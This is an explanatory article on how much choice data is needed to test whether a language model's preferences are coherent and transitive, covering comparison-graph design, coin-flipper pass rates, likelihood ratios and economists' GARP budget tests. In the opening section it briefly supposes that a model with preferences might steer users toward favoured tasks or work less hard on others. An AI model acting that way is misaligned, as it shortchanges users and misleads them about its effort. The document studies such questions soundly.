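# How much choice data a test of coherent, transitive preferences in a language model needs

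## What a coherence test is and why passing it can mean little

A coherence test checks whether a chooser's decisions fit together into one ranking of the options. Economists and psychologists devised such tests for people, and researchers now run them on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They ask a model to choose between pairs of options and look for contradictions among its choices. When contradictions are rare, they tend to conclude that the model has coherent preferences. Rare contradictions support that conclusion only if a model without coherent preferences would probably have contradicted itself more often on the same questions.

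The smallest case has three options. Suppose researchers ask a model to choose once between A and B, once between B and C, and once between A and C, and it picks A, B and A. These answers fit the ranking A, B, C. Three questions with two possible answers each allow eight answer patterns, and six of them each match one of the six ways to rank three options. The other two form a cycle, either A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse. Three options with all three comparisons observed form a closed triad, and a closed triad whose answers form a cycle is a circular triad. A chooser that flips a fair coin for every answer produces each pattern equally often, so it avoids a cycle 75% of the time. One closed triad without a cycle is therefore weak evidence that a model is coherent.

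### Why researchers want to know

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons for asking whether models have preferences. A model that favours some tasks may steer users toward them or work less hard on others. A model without stable preferences may accept a Dutch book, a series of deals that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. If models do have preferences, these might support claims about AI welfare and give people and AI systems a basis for trade.

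The Dutch-book worry has a classic illustration in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any swap she likes. She arrives with A, pays to swap it for C, pays again to swap C for B, and pays a third time to get A back. She now has the stamp she came with and 30 cents less. (The trick needs her to go on finding each swap worth some money however many she has already made, and the entry treats that assumption as open to dispute.)

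Other researchers care more about prediction. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that nobody can trust an agent whose choice in one situation gives no clue to its choice in the next. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, are concerned with AI risk. They argue that the danger from a capable system depends partly on what it is inclined to do, and that if its values were coherent, researchers could find, inspect and change them. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, ask whether a model that gives acceptable moral answers weighs moral values at all. If its verdicts form a cycle, they can't come from a ranking of values. They add that a consistent ranking wouldn't show that the model weighs moral values, because a process with no moral content could also produce one.

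Even a model that clearly passes a coherence test may not work harder for the outcomes it ranks high. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted rankings to the choices of seven models, and the rankings correctly predicted an average of 94% of the comparisons not used in the fitting. They then told each model that winning a writing competition would bring about either an outcome it ranked high or one it ranked low. Blind judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the models were simply urged to try hard, judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time, so the experiment could have detected an effect.

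### Preferences, orderings and rationalizable choices

A chooser prefers one option to another when it rates the first above the second. A preference ordering is a ranking of options, with ties allowed, that is complete and transitive. Complete means that for any two options, the chooser prefers the first, prefers the second or is indifferent. Transitive means that if the chooser holds A to be at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then it also holds A to be at least as good as C. If preferences over a finite set of options have both properties, we can give each option a number, called its utility, so that the option with the higher number is always the preferred one. Mazeika and colleagues call preferences with both properties "coherent".

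A forced choice, in which the chooser must name one of two options, mainly tests transitivity. The format makes the chooser's preferences look complete, because a chooser who cannot compare two options still has to name one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that many decision theorists deny that rationality requires completeness. A reasonable chooser could therefore pick arbitrarily between options it cannot compare and end up with cyclic choices only because the format forced it to choose.

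The term "revealed preference" goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson, who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, proposed in 1938 to define preferences through choices, without reference to mental states. Language model researchers use the term more narrowly. Mazeika and colleagues mostly collect stated preferences by asking which of two outcomes the model would prefer, and the answer has no consequences. Wang and colleagues make the model start on the task it picks, and they call these choices revealed. In both cases the evidence consists of choices. "The model prefers A" need only mean that the model behaves as if preference orderings had generated its answers, which is all that Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) claim in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*.

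Choices are rationalizable when some preference ordering could have produced them. The answers A, B, A in the opening example are rationalizable, and the answers A, B, C are not. Rationalizability is a property of a finite set of choices, not of how the chooser arrived at them, and most problems with coherence tests start from this. Three answers picked by coin flips are rationalizable three times in four, even though no ordering produced them. Ajayi and colleagues make a related complaint about utilities. They write that philosophers often argue that such representations are easy to construct, and that the real test is whether the preferences carry over to new cases.

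### How a forced choice reaches a model

Mazeika and colleagues show the model two descriptions of the world, labeled A and B, and ask, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model must reply with only the letter. The outcomes range from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Wasson and colleagues instead show two one-sentence descriptions of moral violations and ask the model for the number of the worse one.

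A model's choice can depend on things unrelated to the options themselves, such as their order, their labels or the wording of the question. Researchers therefore commonly ask each question in both orders, and Chawla and colleagues also use four wordings and random labels. The choice can also change when the same question is repeated, so Ajayi and colleagues ask about each pair twenty times, ten in each order, and count how often the model picks each option. Instead of repeating the question, Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities that the model assigns to "1" and "2" before it answers.

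In the simplest analysis, researchers treat the option with more than half of the wins (or of the probability) as preferred, then look for loops. Mazeika and colleagues drew sets of three options at random and estimated the chance of a loop, which fell below 1% for the largest models.

### Null hypothesis, rival behaviour and power

Coherence tests often take coherence as the null hypothesis, the claim that researchers retain unless the data contradict it. In *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026) define the size of a test as the largest probability of rejecting the null when it is true, and its power as the probability of rejecting the null when a particular alternative is true. In a coherence test, that alternative is the rival behaviour, a specific rule for answering without a preference ordering, such as flipping a coin.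 For the single triad, the size is zero if a coherent chooser never slips, and the power against coin-flipping is 25%.

Power can only be calculated against a named rival, and it can vary widely from one rival to another. For example, a chooser that always picks the first option in the prompt answers A, B and A to the questions "A or B", "B or C" and "A or C". Those answers are transitive, so it passes every time and the power against it is zero. If the last question is changed to "C or A", the same chooser answers A, B and C, which is a loop, so it fails every time and the power is 100%. Against a chooser that flips a coin, the power is 25% with either wording.

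A test with coherence as the null hypothesis assumes that preferences are coherent unless the data show otherwise, so incoherent preferences can easily pass when there is little data. Gauthier and colleagues compare this to a student who might pass a ten-question multiple-choice exam by guessing. Choices made by coin flip pass a test of one triad 75% of the time, but they pass a test of ten triads that share no options, thirty comparisons in all, only 5.6% of the time. Finding no departure from transitivity in a single triad therefore mostly reflects how small the test is.

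Rejecting the null, by contrast, takes data that the null can't easily explain. Chawla and colleagues' null was a single ordering with random noise around it. They gave seven models all 1,225 pairs from each set of 50 items, many times, and rejected that null in nearly every combination of model and item set, so their design was able to detect departures from a single ordering.

Other analyses use random choice as the null hypothesis. Rejecting it supports the claim that a model is more consistent than random, which is much weaker than the claim that its preferences are coherent. Suppose researchers observe a hundred separate triads and find ten circular ones. Random choice would produce 25 on average, and ten or fewer less than one time in a thousand, so the researchers can reject it. But a model that followed an ordering without error would produce none. The ten circular triads might come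 from a model that ranks all the options but sometimes answers carelessly, or from one that ranks some options and guesses about the rest. Rejecting random choice doesn't help to distinguish the two. The cycle rate below 1% in *Utility Engineering* is likewise far below the 25% expected from random choice, but it is evidence against another choice rule only if that rule would usually produce more cycles.

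### What a pass is worth

The evidential weight of a pass is a ratio of two probabilities:

P(pass if coherent) / P(pass if rival)

Statisticians call this a likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, it is the factor by which a pass should multiply the odds that the chooser is coherent rather than following the rival rule, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. On a single triad, an error-free coherent chooser always passes and a coin passes 75% of the time, which gives a ratio of 1/0.75, or 1.33. A pass should then raise a 50% probability of coherence to 57%. If the coherent chooser errs on one answer in ten, it passes only 91% of the time and the ratio drops to 1.21.

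For an error-free chooser, the ratio is 1/(1 − power), so passing a test with 95% power gives a ratio of 20. But a failure rules out an error-free ordering however small the test, because such an ordering can't produce even one loop.

The same arithmetic applies to economists' budget tests, in which the chooser divides money among goods at given prices. The no-cycle condition in these tests is GARP, the generalized axiom of revealed preference. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, work through an example with two goods and two budgets. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) reports the pass rate of simulated random choosers on the same budgets given to a GPT model. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), which studies whether people weigh several decisions jointly or one at a time, reports pass rates for tests ranging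 from very weak to very strong.

| Design | Random choosers who pass | Weight of a pass, error-free chooser |
|---|---|---|
| Two budgets, two goods (Crawford and Tian) | 82% | 1.2 |
| Three options, all 3 pairs once | 75% | 1.33 |
| Weakest test in *Revealing Choice Bracketing* | 43% | 2.3 |
| Seven options, all 21 pairs once | 0.24% | 416 |
| Budgets in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* | 0.1% | 1,000 |
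| Strongest test in *Revealing Choice Bracketing* | 0.00001% | 10 million |

A reader who learns only that a chooser passed can't tell which row of the table applies. Allowing errors also moves a design up the table. If the weakest test in *Revealing Choice Bracketing* allows two errors, 59% of random choosers pass instead of 43%, and the weight of a pass falls to at most 1.7.

Every figure in the table assumes that the alternative to coherent preferences is random choice, so a pass that is strong evidence against random choice can still be weak evidence against another explanation. The row for seven options matches the design of Wasson and colleagues, who compared violations of seven moral principles. In 36 of their 60 sets of 21 comparisons, the options that the model favoured formed a ranking, which would happen by chance in about one set in 416. But when they swapped which violation came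 first in the prompt, the ranking (or the pattern of violations) changed in 26 of 30 cases. The passes therefore almost rule out random choice, but they are much weaker evidence against a rule that responds partly to position.

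## Checking that the questions could produce a contradiction

Some sets of questions can't expose incoherence, because every possible set of answers fits some ranking. Suppose researchers ask a model to choose between A and B, between B and C, and between C and D. The model can answer in eight ways, and each fits some ranking of the four options. Researchers can spot this problem before they ask anything by drawing the design as a comparison graph, with a point for each option and a line between each pair the model will compare.

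For now, we assume that the chooser is never indifferent and answers one question about each pair. Both assumptions matter, and later parts of this section drop them.

### Why a contradiction needs a closed loop

Each answer turns a line into an arrow from the chosen option to the rejected one. If the arrows form a cycle, no ranking fits the answers. Otherwise, at least one ranking does. To find one, we can start at any option, move to one that beat it, and keep going in the same way. Without a cycle, this walk never revisits an option, so it must end at an option that nothing beat. We put that option first in the ranking, remove it, and repeat with the rest. Stanley (1973), in *Acyclic orientations of graphs*, states the same equivalence between rankings and the absence of cycles for graphs in general.

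A cycle of arrows can occur only along a closed loop of lines. A connected graph without closed loops is a tree, and it has one line fewer than it has points. The chain from A to D is a tree. A star is also a tree, and researchers produce one when they compare each outcome only with a single fixed baseline. On a tree, every answer pattern is rationalizable, so every chooser passes. The test therefore has zero power against every rival, and a pass has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1.

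Adding one more comparison between options already in a tree always closes a loop. Learning theorists express this limit as the VC dimension, which *Recovering utility* (2023) defines for preferences as the size of the largest sample that some utility function can fit perfectly, whatever the choices are. *Semantic Sort* (2013), a paper on teaching computers which words are related, puts the VC dimension of strict rankings at one less than the number of items. Any n different comparisons among n options can therefore produce a contradiction. With fewer comparisons, whether a contradiction is possible depends on which options are compared with each other.

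The number of independent loops in a graph is

comparisons − options + separate pieces

where a piece is a group of options that the lines connect to one another. Zero means that the test can't fail.

### How often a coin-flipper passes

One loop is enough to make failure possible, but it may still be very unlikely. A chooser that flips a fair coin for each of m comparisons produces all 2^m answer patterns equally often, so its pass rate is

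patterns without a cycle / 2^m

Graph theorists call a pattern without a cycle an acyclic orientation. Let P(t) be the number of ways to color the points with t colors so that no line joins two points of the same color. P(t) is a polynomial in t, and Stanley proved that its value at t = −1, ignoring the sign, is the number of acyclic orientations. For a triangle, the first point can have any of t colors, the second t − 1 and the third t − 2, so P(t) = t(t − 1)(t − 2). At t = −1 this is −6, which matches the six patterns without a cycle in a closed triad.

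Sagan (2021), in *The Amazing Chromatic Polynomial*, works through a triangle with a fourth point attached by a single line. Adding that line doubles both the number of acyclic orientations, from 6 to 12, and the total number of patterns, from 8 to 16, so random answers still pass 75% of the time. The added comparison may help researchers rank the fourth option, but it doesn't test coherence, and neither does any other comparison that isn't part of a loop.

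Stanley's proof also contains a rule for counting acyclic orientations without polynomials. For any comparison, the total is the count with that comparison deleted plus the count with its two options merged into one. For example, in a ring of four options, each compared with its two neighbors, deleting a comparison leaves a chain with 8 acyclic orientations, and merging its two options leaves a triangle with 6. The ring therefore has 14 acyclic orientations out of 16 possible patterns, so a model that answers by coin flip passes 87.5% of the time.

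The count is easiest when researchers compare every pair in a set of n options. Each of the n! rankings then produces a different pattern, and a coin-flipper's pass rate is

n! / 2^(n(n−1)/2)

| Options, all pairs compared once | Comparisons | Patterns without a cycle | Coin-flippers who pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 of 8 | 75% | 1.33 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 of 64 | 37.5% | 2.7 |
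| 5 | 10 | 120 of 1,024 | 11.7% | 8.5 |
| 6 | 15 | 720 of 32,768 | 2.2% | 46 |
| 7 | 21 | 5,040 of 2,097,152 | 0.24% | 416 |

The last column assumes that a coherent chooser makes no errors. A coin-flipper's pass rate falls quickly as options are added because a seventh option, for example, multiplies the number of rankings by 7 but the number of answer patterns by 64. A coin-flipper that answered every pair from one of Chawla and colleagues' 50-item sets once would pass less than one time in 10^304, so coin-flipping is no longer a useful comparison at that size.

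### Ten comparisons in four arrangements

Suppose researchers can ask only ten questions. The questions could form a tree on 11 options, a ring of 10 options, three separate triads with one comparison left over, or all the pairs from a set of 5 options.

| Arrangement | Independent loops | Coin-flippers who pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | A 50% probability of coherence becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
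| Tree, 11 options | 0 | 100% | 1 | 50% |
| Ring, 10 options | 1 | 99.8% | 1.002 | 50.05% |
| Three triads and a spare pair, 11 options | 3 | 42.2% | 2.4 | 70% |
| Complete set, 5 options | 6 | 11.7% | 8.5 | 90% |

A ring of ten has only two contradictory patterns, one with all the arrows clockwise and the other with all of them counterclockwise. The other 1,022 patterns pass. In the complete set, 904 of the 1,024 patterns contain a cycle. Both designs have ten questions and 1,024 possible answer patterns, so the difference comes entirely from how the comparisons are connected.

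The ring test can detect some intransitive choosers. One that always picks the clockwise neighbor fails it every time, whereas no chooser can fail the tree test.

The complete set covers only 5 options, while the tree covers 11. Researchers who want to make claims about a broader range of outcomes could use separate triads, but these require many comparisons. Getting a coin-flipper's pass rate below 5% takes 11 separate triads, or 33 comparisons, which give a pass rate of 4.2% and a likelihood ratio of 24. One complete set of 6 options gets the pass rate down to 2.2% with 15 comparisons, because each comparison belongs to four triads instead of one and so has more chances to be part of a circular triad. If coverage matters, two separate complete sets of 5 are a better compromise than separate triads. They use 20 comparisons on 10 options, and a coin-flipper passes both only 1.4% of the time,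 though this design doesn't test whether the chooser is consistent between the two sets.

Pairs drawn at random from a large pool form few closed triads (three options all compared with one another). With 150 random pairs among 100 options, the expected number is only about 4.4, so a model that answers by coin flip would pass a test for circular triads alone about a third of the time. Searching the same answers for cycles of every length would catch it much more often, because the graph of pairs has at least 51 independent loops, most of them involving more than three options.

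Exact counting becomes impractical on large, irregular graphs, but simulation is easy. Each run decides every comparison by coin flip and passes if the results contain no cycle. The share of 10,000 runs that pass estimates how often random answers would pass. If none pass, the true rate is probably below 0.03%.

### Adaptive questions and repeated questions

The pass rates above assume that researchers fix the list of questions in advance. *Semantic Sort* mentions a way to get a ranking with fewer questions. If preferences are transitive, a sorting algorithm can order n items with roughly n log n comparisons. An efficient algorithm skips questions whose answers follow from earlier ones. If the model picks A over B and B over C, the algorithm skips the comparison between A and C, which is the only one that could have contradicted those two answers.

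A model that answers at random therefore always passes a test based on this kind of sorting algorithm. The finished comparison graph may well contain closed loops, even though no answer could have produced a contradiction. For example, if A beats B and C beats B, the algorithm asks about A and C, which closes the triad, but either answer fits a ranking. To test coherence, researchers who rank options by sorting need extra questions chosen without regard to the earlier answers.

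Repeating questions can make a test seem better at detecting cycles than it is. Suppose researchers use their ten questions to ask about five unrelated pairs twice each, and count any changed answer as a failure. A coin-flipper passes only 3.1% of the time, less often than with the complete set of 5. But a chooser that firmly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A passes every time, because the design tests only whether answers are stable. If the researchers instead combine the repeats into one majority answer per pair and then look for cycles, they still can't find any when the pairs form a tree, however often they ask each question.

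### Choices from larger menus

Researchers can also offer three or more options at once. A choice of x from the menu {x, y, z} ranks x above y and z but doesn't show how y compares with z. In the graph, this choice is two arrows leaving x.

Menus that share no options can't conflict. Two menus that share only one option can't either, because a contradiction between them requires the chooser to pick x over y from one and y over x from the other. Three or more menus can also conflict through a cycle of choices, even when no two of the choices contradict each other. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, gives the example of {x, y, z}, {w, z} and {x, y, w}. A chooser that picks x, then z, then w has put x above z, z above w and w above x. These menus allow 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 answer patterns, and 8 of them contain a contradiction. A chooser that picks at random from each menu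 passes 56% of the time, so the likelihood ratio of a pass, for a coherent chooser against a random one, is 1.8.

No number of pairwise questions can test whether a single ranking also explains a model's choices from larger menus. A model might pick x over y, y over z and x over z, but pick y when it sees all three together. No single ranking fits these choices, because adding z reverses the choice between x and y. To detect the reversal, researchers need at least one larger menu that contains a pair they also ask about separately.

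Such a menu can also make the test much more powerful. Adding the menu of all three options to a closed triad raises the number of answer patterns from 8 to 24, but still only 6 pass, because each ranking allows just one choice from the larger menu. The extra question lowers the random pass rate from 75% to 25% and raises the likelihood ratio from 1.33 to 4.

The menus in Gerasimou's own experiment overlapped heavily. He gave 138 people all 50 possible menus of two, three or four options drawn from six pairs of gift cards. People could pick more than one option from a menu. For each person, he calculated the fewest choices he would have to discard for the rest to fit an ordering, with ties allowed. None of 10,000 simulated random choosers needed fewer than 25 discards, while 15 or fewer were enough for 100 of the 138 people. This design could clearly separate people from random choosers,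 even though only five people's choices fitted an ordering perfectly.

### Indifference can excuse any answers

All the pass rates so far assume that choosing A over B means A is strictly better. But an indifferent chooser also has to name an option, so a forced choice can show only that A is at least as good as B. If a model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, its answers still fit an ordering that ranks all three as equal. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017) note in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* that complete indifference is consistent with any behavior. Unless researchers restrict indifference, every chooser passes every forced-choice test, and comparing all pairs of the seven options can't reveal a contradiction any more than the tree can.

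Economists distinguish two standards for whether a preference explains a set of choices. In *Preference Identification* (2017), Chambers, Echenique and Lambert call a preference a strong rationalization if it ranks the chosen option strictly above the rejected one, and a weak rationalization if it ranks the chosen option at least as high. Language model researchers who count cycles are using the strong standard, even if they don't say so.

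The strong standard makes it possible to fail the test, but a failure doesn't necessarily mean that preferences are intransitive. A single cycle rules out an error-free ranking without ties, but it doesn't rule out an ordering with ties. A chooser who is indifferent among three options and picks at random has complete and transitive preferences, yet will produce a circular triad a quarter of the time. Gerasimou's results suggest that ties can be very common. Of the 100 people who came close to fitting an ordering, 83 had at least one tie in the ordering that fitted them best.

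Another way to make a contradiction possible is to assume that more is better. Let A be a charity receiving $1,000, A+ the same charity receiving $1,100, and B a town getting a new park. Suppose the model picks A over B and B over A+. Then A is at least as good as B, which is at least as good as A+. If A+ is strictly better than A, this is a contradiction even when indifference is allowed. Economists' budget tests also rely on this assumption.

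With this assumption, the test also checks whether the chooser prefers more to less, so a chooser who would rather the charity received less could fail despite having coherent preferences. The assumption also requires options whose order everyone can agree on in advance. Chambers and colleagues consider it sensible for bundles of goods and for lotteries over money, but unreasonable for collections of dissimilar objects, where it would force everyone to share the same ranking. A list that includes both pet parrots and AI property rights looks much more like the second case. Researchers could add amounts to some of its outcomes, but I see no natural way to order the whole list from less to more.

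Under a weaker assumption, local strictness, whenever x is at least as good as y, there are options very close to x and y where one is strictly preferred to the other. This rules out total indifference, but it only makes sense when options can vary by small degrees. Even then, Chambers and colleagues, who don't require preferences to be transitive, warn that in many common settings some locally strict preference fits any finite set of choices. So local strictness won't help a test built on a short list of outcomes.

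Researchers can instead let the chooser report a tie. With three possible answers per pair, a triad has 27 patterns, and 13 of them fit an ordering with ties. A chooser that picks among the three answers at random therefore passes 48% of the time, compared with 75% under forced choice. But a chooser that always reports a tie passes every time. Three people in Gerasimou's experiment chose everything on every menu, and he excluded them as completely uninformative. His experiment discouraged this by giving anyone who chose the whole menu a random item from it. A language model answering hypothetical questions has no such reason to avoid ties, so a test that allows them needs a limit on how many it accepts.

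### A checklist to run before collecting data

1. Draw the comparison graph from the actual list of questions, after any random sampling of pairs. Calculate comparisons − options + separate pieces. If the result is zero, no answers could count against coherence, and the design needs more loops.
2. Find the comparisons that lie on no loop. To check one, delete it and see whether any path still connects its two options. If none does, that question adds nothing to the test, so leave it out of any count of how many comparisons support the claim.
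3. If the questions include menus of three or more, check which pairs of options appear together in more than one menu. If the claim covers the effect of adding an option, make sure that some pair appears both alone and inside a larger menu.
4. Decide what a choice means when the chooser might be indifferent, and write the decision down. If the model can report ties, decide in advance what to do with a model that reports almost nothing else.
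5. Invent one set of answers that should fail and one that follows a known ranking, and run the analysis code on both. A bug that misses cycles looks exactly like a coherent model.
6. Simulate coin-flippers on the exact questions, with the same pass rule and the same allowance for errors. If later questions depend on earlier answers, simulate the whole procedure, since the finished graph will overstate the power.
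7. Divide the share of coherent choosers expected to pass by the share of coin-flippers who pass. If the result is close to 1, rearrange the questions before paying for more of them. Then repeat the simulation with whatever rule the model seems most likely to be following instead of a preference ordering.

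## Measuring the power of tests on budget choices

One choice in a budget test reveals far more than a choice between two options, because the chooser passes over every other bundle of goods the money could have bought. Economists also assume that more of a good is better, since otherwise indifference between all bundles could explain any set of choices. They have run these tests on national spending records, on people in laboratories and, more recently, on GPT models. A set of budgets can still make the test too easy to pass, and economists have several ways to measure how easy it is.

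### What a choice from a budget reveals

Suppose researchers observe T choices among K goods. For choice number t, pₜ is the list of K prices and xₜ is the list of K quantities bought. The expression pₜ·xₜ is the cost of the purchase, found by multiplying each price by its quantity and adding up. Likewise, pₜ·xₛ is what the bundle bought in choice s would have cost at the prices of choice t. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, give the standard definitions:

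- xₜ is directly revealed preferred to xₛ if pₜ·xₜ ≥ pₜ·xₛ. The chooser could have afforded xₛ but bought xₜ.
- xₜ is strictly directly revealed preferred to xₛ if pₜ·xₜ > pₜ·xₛ. Buying xₛ would have left money over for a little more of everything, so xₜ must be better than xₛ and not merely as good.
- xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ if a chain of direct comparisons leads from xₜ to xₛ.

The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ, then xₛ is not strictly directly revealed preferred to xₜ, which means pₛ·xₛ ≤ pₛ·xₜ.

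The economist Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 why this condition matters. A utility function U rationalizes the data if, for every choice t, U(xₜ) is at least as high as U(x) for any bundle x that cost no more. Hjertstrand (2019), in *Power Against Random Expenditure Allocation for Revealed Preference Tests*, states Afriat's theorem in the form that Hal Varian gave it in 1982: a continuous, strictly increasing and concave utility function rationalizes the data if and only if the data satisfy GARP. (Concave means that a mixture of two bundles has at least the average of their utilities, weighted in the same proportions.)

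The theorem also limits what a budget test can detect, because if any strictly increasing utility function fits the choices, a concave one does too. A chooser who dislikes mixtures and always wants a lot of one thing can therefore pass, and no number of ordinary budgets will reveal that preference.

### The test as an algorithm

Alston and Chalfant, in *Consumer Demand Analysis According to GARP*, organize the calculation around a table of costs. The full test has four steps:

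1. Calculate pₜ·xₛ for every pair of choices and put it in row t, column s.
2. In each row, mark every bundle that cost no more than the one bought. These marks are the direct comparisons.
3. If t leads to s and s leads to r, mark that t leads to r. Repeat until no new marks appear. Mathematicians call the result the transitive closure.
4. Look for a pair in which t leads to s but xₜ cost strictly less than xₛ at the prices of choice s. One such pair violates GARP.

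Step 3 matters because a set of choices can be inconsistent even when no two of them conflict. Suppose a chooser has $2 on each of three occasions and buys one unit of a single good each time:

| Occasion | Price of good 1 | Price of good 2 | Price of good 3 | Bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $2 | $1 | $3 | Good 1 |
| Second | $3 | $2 | $1 | Good 2 |
| Third | $1 | $3 | $2 | Good 3 |

The chooser bought good 1 when good 2 was cheaper, then good 2 when good 3 was cheaper, then good 3 when good 1 was cheaper. Any two of these purchases are consistent, but all three form a cycle. Such cycles require at least three goods because, as Andreoni and colleagues note, every violation of GARP with two goods includes a direct contradiction between two choices.

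### Two budgets that cross

The smallest useful test has two goods and two budgets. In one example, the prices are (1, 2) on the first budget and (2, 1) on the second, with $6 to spend on each. The first budget line runs from 6 units of good 1 to 3 units of good 2, and the second from 3 units of good 1 to 6 units of good 2. They cross at (2, 2).

On the first line, every bundle with less than 2 units of good 1 costs less than $6 at the second budget's prices. These bundles make up one third of the line. By symmetry, one third of the second line lies inside the first budget. The chooser violates GARP only by choosing from both of these thirds, for example (1, 2.5) on the first budget and (2.5, 1) on the second. Each of these bundles costs $4.50 at the other budget's prices, so in each choice the chooser could have bought the other bundle and had $1.50 left.

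A chooser that picks a point on each line uniformly at random lands in both thirds, and so fails the test, with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. The test therefore has 11% power against random choice. If a coherent chooser never errs, it is 1/(8/9) = 1.125 times as likely to pass as a random one, so a pass raises a 50% probability of coherence to 53%. Andreoni and colleagues report similar power, about 12%, for their own pair of crossing budgets.

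### Budgets that never cross

Raising the income on one budget can reduce even this low power to zero. If the second budget in the example is $9 instead of $6, two thirds of the first line lies inside the second budget, but only one ninth of the second line lies inside the first, so power falls to 7.4%. At $12 the lines meet only at a corner and power is zero. Above $12 they don't meet, so the chooser could reverse its tastes between the two choices and still pass.

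Two budgets cross only if the second can buy more of one good and less of another than the first. When incomes grow steadily and relative prices barely move, each year's budget can buy more of everything than the last, so national spending data is poorly suited to detecting violations. In 41 years of US consumption data, Sippel (1996), in *A Note on the Power of Revealed Preference Tests with Afriat Inefficiency*, found only one crossing, between the 1948 and 1949 budgets.

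Even without a simulation, the table of costs shows how serious the problem is. In annual US meat data that Alston and Chalfant discuss, consumers could have afforded an earlier year's bundle in 581 comparisons but a later year's bundle in only 73. In their quarterly Australian data, the two counts are much closer, at 1,427 and 1,456. Alston and Chalfant caution that such counts show only that violations are feasible, not that they are likely.

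Extra assumptions can make choices comparable even where budgets don't cross. The Australian data satisfied GARP, but some observations failed when Alston and Chalfant also assumed that spending on each meat rises in proportion to total meat spending. The data would fit that assumption only if consumers' tastes had shifted away from chicken and toward beef, and most observers believed the opposite. The assumption made the test stricter, but the failures could easily have occurred because the assumption was wrong.

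### Simulating random spenders

With more than a few budgets, no simple formula gives the probability that a random chooser violates GARP. Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, proposed to estimate it by simulation. His rival behaviour came from a 1962 paper by Gary Becker, in which consumers spend their whole budget but pick a point on the budget line at random. The procedure is:

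1. Keep the prices and total spending of every budget in the actual test.
2. For each budget, draw random spending shares that add up to 1, with every combination equally likely. To do this, draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each good, take the negative of its logarithm, and divide by the sum over all goods.
3. Multiply each share by total spending and divide by the good's price to get a quantity.
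4. Run the GARP test on the simulated purchases.
5. Repeat many times. The share of simulated choosers who violate GARP is the Bronars power.

Sippel reports that Bronars ran 200 simulations on US aggregate data, and calls the power Bronars found "surprisingly high". It was high partly because Bronars divided total consumption by population, which removes some of the growth and makes more budgets cross. An estimate from 200 runs can also be off by up to 7 percentage points in either direction, compared with about 1 point for 10,000 runs.

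Bronars also tried two less extreme kinds of randomness, and a test's measured power depends heavily on which of the three is used. Andreoni and colleagues applied all three to an altruism experiment in which 142 people each made eight decisions about dividing tokens between themselves and someone else. The value of a token to each person varied across decisions, so the two payoffs worked like goods with changing prices. When simulated choosers picked any division with equal probability, 75% violated GARP. When their choices clustered around equal spending on both goods, 59% did. When the randomness centered on what participants had chosen on average, 44% did. An error-free chooser is therefore 4 times as likely to pass as the first kind of random chooser, but only 1.8 times as likely as the third.

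Most researchers report only the first figure, which can mislead when real choosers stay away from the places where budgets cross. Suppose the lines cross near an equal split but everyone spends nearly all their money on one good. Random choosers often land near the crossing, so Bronars power is high, yet the test would probably miss any inconsistency in the choices people actually make. (One response is to build the random choosers by resampling real choices, a method called bootstrapping.)

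### The efficiency index and the price of forgiveness

GARP is unforgiving. A chooser who violates it by one cent fails just like one who violates it by half the budget. The efficiency index, also called Afriat's index or the CCEI, measures how serious the violations are. It multiplies every budget by a number e between 0 and 1 and counts xₜ as directly revealed preferred to xₛ only if

e × pₜ·xₜ ≥ pₜ·xₛ

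With e = 0.9, for example, a rejected bundle counts only if it cost at most 90% of the chosen one. The index is the largest e at which no violation remains. In the two-budget example, the chooser who bought (1, 2.5) and (2.5, 1) passed over a $4.50 bundle each time, with $6 to spend, so the index is 4.5/6 = 0.75. If one of the rejected bundles had cost $5.70, the index would be 0.95, because breaking one link breaks the cycle. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds the exact index for larger data sets (*Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests*).

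A score of 1 doesn't guarantee that the choices satisfy GARP. If a chooser picks (2, 2) on the first budget and (2.5, 1) on the second, the choices violate GARP, but shrinking the budgets even slightly removes the violation. In the altruism experiment, 9% of participants violated GARP but only 3% had a score below 1. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024) calls an index accurate if only rationalizable data get a perfect score, and finds that many standard indices are inaccurate, though essentially accurate in a looser sense.

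Researchers usually choose a threshold and treat anyone above it as close enough to consistent. Varian suggested 0.95. A lower threshold lets more people who make occasional mistakes pass, but it also lets more random choosers pass. In the two-budget example, the power at threshold e is ((2e − 1)/3)² for any e of at least 0.5, so it falls from 11.1% at a threshold of 1 to 9.0% at 0.95 and 7.1% at 0.90.

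The loss can be far greater when prices vary little. Alston and Chalfant describe a consumer with $10,000 who faces prices of $99 and $101 in one period and $100 and $100 in the next. The consumer spends 10% of the budget on the first good in the first period and 90% in the second. Tastes have almost reversed, and the choices violate GARP, but the index is still 0.992 because each rejected bundle cost about 99.2% as much as the chosen one. On these two budgets, random choosers violate GARP 25% of the time, and no choices can fail at a threshold of 0.99.

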